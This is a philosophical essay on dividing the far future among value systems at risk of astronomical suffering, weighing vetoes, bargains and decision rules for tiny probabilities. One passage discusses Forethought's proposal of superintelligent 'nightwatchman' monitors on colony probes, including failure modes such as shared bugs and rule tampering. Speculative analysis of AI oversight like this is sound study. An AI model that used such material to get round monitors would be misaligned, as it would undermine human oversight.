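Perhaps a value system too dangerous to act without limits could still have a share of the future with conditions attached. A ban on creating tormented minds would help most with happiness-only utilitarians and paperclip makers, because it would make up for their lack of concern for suffering. They would have little reason to resist it unless painless methods required far more resources. A movement that wanted endless punishment would resist it fiercely.

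People would first have to agree on what counts as torment. The ban could forbid most computing if it covered everything that might conceivably feel pain, but might leave nearly all the victims unprotected if it covered only biological brains. It would also have to allow for the pain in a good life, such as grief or the last miles of a marathon, without creating a loophole for torturers.

Someone then has to check what each mind is experiencing, which is difficult from a distance. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth agrees to produce "hedonium", matter arranged to create pleasure, if Andy in the Andromeda galaxy will run digital copies of Earl. Computers running copies of Earl would look much like computers producing hedonium, so Earl couldn't easily tell whether Andy was keeping the bargain. If Andy cheated, the news would take about two million years to reach Earth. Computers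 running minds in agony might look the same too.

This is why Forethought wants to put a superintelligent nightwatchman on every probe. It would have to be more powerful than everyone else in its star system. It would inspect computers, watch for new industry and new AIs that might challenge it, and stop any ship from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. Legitimate authorities could send it new rules as people learned more. Rogue actors might rewrite the rules if they were too easy to change, but making them too hard to change could let early mistakes last forever.

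A nightwatchman this powerful is itself dangerous. If every nightwatchman has the same design, one bug could affect every colony. Using many designs makes that less likely but raises the chance that at least one is faulty. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It also suggests that they could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, but admits that this would not prevent suffering risks.

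The four value systems from the earlier example show when a monitor is worth having. Suppose it prevents 999 out of 1,000 catastrophes but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one itself. For A, the most dangerous of the four, the monitor lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000. If A's chance of a good outcome stays at 50%, it now passes at any suffering weight up to about 4,500, compared with 50 before. For D, the safest, the monitor raises the risk from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 10,000.

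### Tomasik's bargain

Limits are easier to enforce if people accept them willingly, as settlers would in Tomasik's bargain with those who worry about suffering. The settlers might agree not to spread wildlife, for example, or not to run simulations or subroutines that suffer.

Tomasik gives other reasons to bargain rather than resist. The people who develop the technology will end up with most of the power, and they will tend to be the people who most want to settle space. After a bitter fight, their opponents would have little influence over them and could become a despised group whose ideas nobody wanted to hear. As allies, the opponents could help decide how settlement happens. The two sides could start now by cancelling donations that work against each other and funding a project they both support. But if the settlers made no concessions, Tomasik would withdraw cooperation until they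 did.

Suppose resistance has a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering that settlement would cause, while a bargain has a 50% chance of reducing it by a fifth. Resistance then prevents 1% of the suffering in expectation and the bargain prevents 10%. With these illustrative numbers, resistance would need a 10% chance of complete success to match the bargain.

The main weakness is that today's space enthusiasts can't bind the people who will settle space. Forethought hopes that superintelligence will make unbreakable contracts possible and help people find bargains they would otherwise miss. For example, if most people care little about digital minds but could protect them with little sacrifice, a minority that cares a great deal could offer something in return. Bargains like this work best between people who want different things, while two groups that each want every galaxy for their own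 god have much less to offer each other.

### Threats and dangerous minorities

Groups that can bargain can also make threats. Forethought's *Better Futures* series considers a case where groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats they can. If good and bad things count equally, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, one from the good those resources would have produced and one from the harm they do. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing, because 99 units of good can't make up for 100 units of harm.

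If suffering has a weight of w, the future is worth having only if carried-out threats use less than 1/(1 + w) of all resources. At a weight of a million, that is about one part in a million. People who give suffering a very heavy weight may therefore have to value preventing threats above almost anything else they could get from a bargain.

A law against threats would help, but Forethought thinks it may be hard to say exactly what the law should forbid. Existing laws ban blackmail and threats of violence, but they let people ask for money by saying they'll be sad without it, even if their sadness would distress the other person.

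Another approach is to make failed bargaining less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two groups on the brink of war might agree to accept the result of a simulated war, as long as the simulated soldiers felt nothing. Neither side has to give up bargaining power or agree about what is fair. However, DiGiovanni warns that people or AIs might already have made commitments that rule out such changes.

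In Forethought's model of moral diversity, having more people in power makes it more likely that at least one is a bodhisattva, but also that at least one is a "destroyer", who alone is enough to reduce the value of the future to zero. Using rough guesses about how common each type is, Forethought estimates that adding people helps until there are about 10,000. It assumes that they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen humans do.

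A future of astronomical suffering would have negative value. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. If that person would cause a hundred times as much harm as a perfect future would do good, the 1% chance is enough to cancel out a 99% chance of a perfect future. Someone who worried about this might want far fewer people in power, though a smaller group would be less likely to include anyone exceptionally good.

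Forethought considers it rather unlikely that a single destroyer could do so much damage, partly because others would see the danger coming. They could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment not to do certain things. That commitment could also rule out creating tormented minds, but compliance would be harder to verify because a torturer needs only a computer.

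## Which step to give up, and whether the method is refuted

Even the safest candidates fail a strict veto, and limits on what they may do with a region can't remove the danger entirely. So there are three claims that can't all be true.

1. Nearly every value system has some chance of causing astronomical suffering, including every one that could realistically hold a share.
2. Any such chance is enough to exclude a value system.
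3. At least one value system may have a share.

The contradiction depends on the second half of claim 1. If some obscure value system were perfectly safe, it could be given the whole future and all three claims would be true, but nobody has described such a system.

We could treat the smallest chances as zero, so that claim 1 no longer holds in practice. We could replace the rule in claim 2 with a more tolerant one. Or we could give up claim 3 and accept that nobody should have a share.

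### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Most of us ignore some dangers because they are unlikely. Discounting makes this habit a rule, under which we choose a probability cutoff and treat anything less likely as impossible. In the example with four candidates for an empty region, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 for A, 1 in 10,000 for B, 1 in a million for C and 1 in 100 million for D. With a cutoff of 1 in 10 million, even someone who uses the veto can admit D.

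Any particular cutoff is hard to justify. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that views which dismiss the usual projects for protecting the long-term future also tend to dismiss voting, wearing a seatbelt and building safer nuclear reactors. A seatbelt is very unlikely to save your life on any one trip. A lifetime of trips adds up to a serious risk, which could justify wearing one, but the risks across a value system's many star systems add up too.

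The verdict can also depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and both ignore any possibility with a chance below 0.3%. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people inside, so he can't ignore the danger and must not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people inside and the other with 101. Each of these outcomes has a 0.2% chance, so she ignores both and fires.

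The same trick would let even A pass a cutoff of 1 in 10 million. If A's catastrophe could have any of a million equally likely numbers of victims, each version would have a chance of only 1 in 100 million. Barrington considers adjusting the cutoff according to how finely we describe the outcomes, but argues that this doesn't solve the problem.

Once a possibility falls below the cutoff, nothing about it matters. D would be rated the same if it were a thousand times safer or if its catastrophe were a thousand times as bad. Barrington adds that ignoring a possibility distorts other decisions, since someone who treats an event as impossible won't take any bet on it. By the same logic, a person who ignored D's chance of catastrophe wouldn't spend a penny on an alarm that could prevent it.

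*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a better version. We start with the worst outcome and work upwards until the probabilities add up to the cutoff, then do the same from the best outcome down. We use the outcomes in these two tails only to break ties. The million versions of A's catastrophe then count together as a 1 in 100 chance, however we describe them.

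But this version gives bizarre results near the cutoff. If the cutoff is one in a million, we should prefer a chance slightly below one in a million of tormenting 10^80 people to a chance slightly above one in a million of tormenting one person. Beckstead and Thomas consider such a view untenable.

### The devil's tickets

Cutoffs are only one way to stop tiny probabilities from determining our decisions, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way has a serious drawback. They imagine that you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. This seems an excellent trade, so you accept. The devil then offers you 100 years, with the chance of success 0.1% lower again, and keeps offering trades on the same pattern. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket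 for 10^50,000 years of happy life, but it has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

Each trade looked good, but together they were a disaster. We could accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and say that the last ticket is better than the first. We could be what they call timid, and refuse one of the trades no matter what finite number of years the devil offered for a minute loss of probability. Otherwise, we have to give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

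The paradox also works with suffering. Start with a year of agony that is certain to happen, and at each step make the agony ten times as long and 0.1% less likely. Each step seems to make things worse. But after 50,000 steps there is almost no chance of any agony, and most people would gladly choose that over the certain year, while a fanatic would choose the certain year.

Anyone who says that a 1 in 100 million chance of any catastrophe, however terrible, is too small to worry about has to be timid somewhere or give up transitivity. The most natural way to be timid about suffering is to hold that its badness levels off, so that beyond a certain amount, more suffering makes the world only slightly worse. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this view. An extra year of misery doesn't seem to matter less because there have already been many others.

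Their example about happy years is even more striking in reverse. Suppose ten billion years of agony is already close to the limit of how bad things can get. A coin toss will give you either those ten billion years or an hour of happiness. You can switch to a gamble that adds one second to the happiness but lengthens the agony to 10^80 years. If badness levels off sharply enough, you should switch.

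A limit also makes the importance of suffering depend on things we can't affect. If distant galaxies already contained enough torment to bring the universe close to the limit, it would hardly matter whether we gave another galaxy to torturers.

Even being timid can lead us to favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was horrible and someone falsified the records. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already near the upper limit of value, so helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. It could therefore be better to do something that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, than to help everyone alive.

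Fanaticism has its own problems. One arises in a lottery where we toss a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The lottery's expected value is infinite, so a fanatic who maximises expected value would rather play than accept any prize it could pay. After winning, they would always want to swap the prize for another game. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics who don't use expected value face a similar problem.

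People who reject fanaticism may still have to act like fanatics if they aren't certain they are right. Suppose you are 99% confident in a theory on which the badness of suffering has a limit, and 1% confident in one on which it doesn't. If you combine the two by adding up their values, weighted by your confidence in each, the total has no limit either. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this could be a reason not to combine moral theories that way. One alternative is to follow the theory you find most credible.

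### Is fanaticism the lesser evil?

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks we should accept fanaticism. In the paper's main example, you can either spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic would fund the research no matter how small that chance is.

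Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong but doubts that we should trust our intuitions about small probabilities. When researchers described a medical operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm, many people considered it no worse than one with no risk.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that a human life is too short for gambles with tiny odds to succeed. Wilkinson answers that so many people make moral choices that some of these gambles will succeed if everyone gambles often enough. This answer is less convincing when the choice is how to divide the whole future, because people may make that choice only once.

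Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems. Suppose you would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large, but you would give up saving one person for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion trillion. If we multiply the numbers of lives in the second choice by 1,000, you must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving far more. Your preference then reverses, even though the two choices have exactly the same structure.

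You could avoid the reversal by refusing to give up even the smallest certain benefit for that chance. But then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities where no benefit at the lower one, however vast, would be better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson's last argument involves the Indus Valley civilisation, which flourished more than 3,000 years ago. Suppose you must choose between a safe option and a risky one, and you don't know how much happiness and misery that civilisation contained. Your choice can't affect those amounts. But if you think either might have been extremely large, adding this uncertainty to both options can make the risky one more likely to reach any given total of value, in which case you should choose it. However, someone who rejects fanaticism and thinks that known facts about the distant past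 are irrelevant can predict that years of archaeology would change their mind, whatever they dug up. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism and concludes that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by this argument or by Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. The galaxy argument assumes that events we can't affect shouldn't change which option is better. Russell shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters.

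In lottery W, we toss a coin until it lands heads, and create two happy lives if this takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer, so W is better than either. Running W both here and in a distant galaxy should therefore be better than running X here and Y there.

Suppose we also toss a bonus coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Each still has the right probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as W, the same total as running W in both places.

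The Indus Valley argument assumes that if we would reach the same verdict whatever we learned, we should reach it now. Fanatics can't follow this principle themselves. If they have to choose between two independent lotteries with endlessly growing prizes, they should choose the one with slightly better prizes. But whatever prize they learn they have won, they will wish they had chosen the other lottery, because they value playing it above any prize.

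Weaker versions of both principles still support fanaticism, but Russell sees less reason to trust a principle that works only in a weakened form, and remains undecided. These are good reasons not to treat fanaticism as established, though they don't make timidity any easier to accept.

Russell also separates fanaticism about gains from fanaticism about losses, and the second kind is more relevant to worst-case suffering. In one of Russell's models, each extra happy life adds half as much value as the one before, so the value of happiness has an upper limit. If we continue the pattern to unhappy lives, each is twice as bad as the one before, so badness has no limit. Someone with these values would never gamble everything on a tiny chance of bliss, but would make great sacrifices to avoid a tiny chance of enough misery.

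Even a fanatic could admit D. Fanaticism means that for any probability, some loss is large enough to outweigh a moderate outcome that is certain, but a region of space may not be able to hold a loss that large. If we maximise expected value and don't give suffering extra weight, D fails only if its catastrophe is more than 50 million times as bad as its success is good. The same stars would power both outcomes, so we would need to explain such a lopsided ratio. This defence fails if the suffering could be infinite, but then leaving the region empty might also carry some chance of infinite suffering.

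### Asking for evidence

Instead of ignoring small probabilities, we could apply the veto only where there is evidence of danger, such as something known to have caused similar suffering before. A movement that wants endless punishment would probably still be vetoed, but a group would pass if its critics could only say that anything is possible.

This makes the veto more sensible, but it can still contradict itself. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that if the evidence for a precaution's own harms meets the same standard, the rule forbids the precaution as well. For example, there is plenty of historical evidence that religious zealots can be cruel and that attempts to suppress a religion can lead to war. A veto based on evidence could therefore forbid both giving zealots a share and using force to deny them one.

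Some defenders of precaution try to avoid the contradiction by considering one danger at a time. On their view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, and the risk of creating resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible, serious harm that our own action might cause.

Gardiner's restricted version of maximin avoids the contradiction because it applies only when the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and requires giving up very little. Steel replies that many decision rules agree in such easy cases, so we can't use those cases to choose a rule for harder ones.

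Rules that people associate with precaution can disagree. Under minimax regret, we choose the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best result we could have had, judging each option by its largest shortfall. If A is the only candidate, giving it the region could turn out up to M worse or up to M better than keeping the region empty. The two options therefore tie under minimax regret, while keeping the region empty is better under maximin.

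Requiring evidence is still worthwhile, because it stops people from excluding a group just because of a frightening story. But it doesn't protect against dangers nobody has thought of. It could also lead us to exclude one group over a well-documented danger with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, while admitting another whose danger is far more likely but poorly understood.

### Filters, weights and the worst 1 percent

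We could instead allow some chance of catastrophe and try to keep it low. Barrington proposes a rule of this kind for people who believe in absolute duties. They first reject any option that does too badly, in expectation, at respecting those duties, then choose the remaining option with the highest expected value. If we rejected every value system with a chance of catastrophe above 1 in 100,000, C and D would remain, and we could choose between them by how much good they were likely to do. Splitting the catastrophe into many versions wouldn't help A, because the rule adds up their risks.

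Giving suffering a finite weight also allows some risk. Preferring the value system whose worst 1% of outcomes are best on average does too, and it focuses on bad outcomes while still accounting for their probabilities.

| Value system | Chance of catastrophe | Part of the worst 1% that is catastrophic | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | All of it | −M |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −0.01M |
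| C (one's own) | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | −0.0001M |
| D | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | −0.000001M |

Maximin ties these four value systems, while the average ranks them from the safest to the most dangerous. If one of them has to get the region, it should be D. But if we can leave the region empty, we should, because an empty region scores 0. Leaving it empty would still be better if we averaged the worst 10% or even the worst half of outcomes, since each of the four has only a 50% chance of a good outcome.

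A more reliable value system could do better. If it had a 99.9% chance of success and the same chance of catastrophe as D, most of its worst 1% of outcomes would be good. It would score about 0.9M and easily beat the empty region.

We could give the original four a better chance by adding the average of the worst hundredth to the ordinary expected value. A would fail, with a total of 0.49M − M, or −0.51M, but the other three would pass. For these four, this is the same as using a suffering weight of 101, because their catastrophes count once in the expected value and another hundred times in the average.

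Choosing 1% is therefore as arbitrary as choosing a weight, and it affects which value systems we can tell apart. If we averaged only the worst millionth of outcomes, A, B and C would all score −M, and only D would score better. All these rules also need probabilities that nobody can measure.

Some arbitrariness seems acceptable. A speed limit of 50 isn't absurd just because 49 would do equally well. A bigger worry is that who gets a galaxy could depend on the choice of numbers, but the veto has the same problem in a worse form, since zero is the only number it allows.

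### Accepting the conclusion

We could also keep the veto and accept that nobody may have a share. An unwelcome conclusion doesn't by itself show that an argument is unsound. A reductio succeeds only if we have more reason to reject the conclusion than to believe all the premises together. Someone who is sure that a decent society may settle an empty galaxy will therefore reject the veto, while someone equally sure that nobody may gamble with other people's torture will conclude that the galaxy should stay empty.

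Pettigrew is similarly cautious about his own argument for hastening extinction. He presents it as a list of premises so that critics have to say which they reject.

- The right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, using some of your own attitudes and some set by morality.
- The correct theory is Buchak's.
- You should apply it with your own probabilities and attitude to risk, as long as they are reasonable, but with moral values for the outcomes.
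- On present evidence, a moderately risk-averse person who does this should support the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew expects many readers to find the conclusion so absurd that they reject the longtermist's values or consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. He takes no side, and he doesn't want the argument to lead anyone to redirect their donations or give up on effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He hopes only that people will think more carefully about risk.

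His neutrality is reasonable, but readers who want to resist the argument can start with the last premise rather than the values. That premise is the easiest to doubt because it depends on how good or bad an ordinary future would be.

Accepting the veto's conclusion is harder than accepting Pettigrew's, because we can support the Quiet End Foundation but cannot obey the veto. The veto forbids giving anyone a share of the region and, as Manson's objection implies, would also forbid leaving it empty, so accepting the conclusion doesn't tell us what to do with the region.

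### What the argument refutes

Barrington's discussion of absolute duties shows the difference between a rule that gives no guidance and one that gives unwelcome guidance. Suppose we treat killing an innocent person as infinitely bad. Every action with any chance of killing someone then has the same infinitely negative expected value, so a certain killing is no worse than a one-in-a-billion risk of one. If almost everything we do carries some risk, the rule can't help us choose.

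If we instead always minimise the risk of killing and use other considerations only to break ties, we get clear instructions, but hardly anyone would want to follow them. As the philosopher Shelly Kagan put it, we would have to stay huddled in a corner and try not to breathe too loudly.

A rule that gives no guidance is useless to everyone, but unwelcome guidance is a problem only for people who have some other reason to think it is wrong. The argument about shares of the future therefore weakens four possible targets to different degrees.

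| Target | If an empty region is sure to stay empty | If every option could end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | Leave the region empty | Every option is forbidden |
| Maximin | Leave the region empty | Options with equally bad worst cases tie |
| Heavy but finite suffering weight | Admit a value system if it is safe enough | Choose the option with the best weighted score |
| Suffering-focused ethics | Depends on the decision rule | Depends on the decision rule |

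The argument refutes the veto as a general rule for dividing the future, since every realistic option carries some risk. A more limited veto could survive, such as refusing to impose a risk of torture when a completely safe alternative is available, but nobody has found such an alternative for a whole galaxy.

Maximin does slightly better, because we can always follow it by choosing any of the tied options. But it ignores probabilities, so it can rank A equal to D or even above it. That is enough to reject it as a rule for giving out shares, except perhaps when some option really guarantees an acceptable result.

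Heavy but finite suffering weights remain defensible. They always give some guidance, although at its most awkward it may require people to exclude themselves in favour of a safer candidate like D. That is unwelcome but not absurd, since a parent might choose a friend as their child's guardian over a less reliable relative who shares all the parent's opinions. People who can't accept the empty region that a weight of a billion would require have a reason to choose a lower weight, but the argument doesn't show that a billion is wrong.

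Suffering-focused ethics is the least damaged, because the exclusion comes mainly from the decision rule, and even a strong negative utilitarian can use expected value instead. A similar veto on behalf of happiness would exclude any value system with some chance of missing the best possible future. It would exclude everyone just as easily, but nobody would conclude that happiness doesn't matter.

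Views with a strict lexical threshold are in a weaker position, because their values include something like the veto. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that nobody can achieve infinite value. They must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to achieve infinite value. If any chance of infinite value outweighs everything finite, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search, and continue until they are completely certain it will fail.

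People with a strict threshold could end up in a similar position, using whole galaxies to make an already tiny chance of unbearable suffering slightly smaller. They can consistently accept this, and some may think it a better use of galaxies than creating happy people. Those who reject it could use a filter like Barrington's and stop once the chance was low enough. But they would then be accepting some risk of unbearable suffering for the sake of happiness, which a strict threshold rules out.
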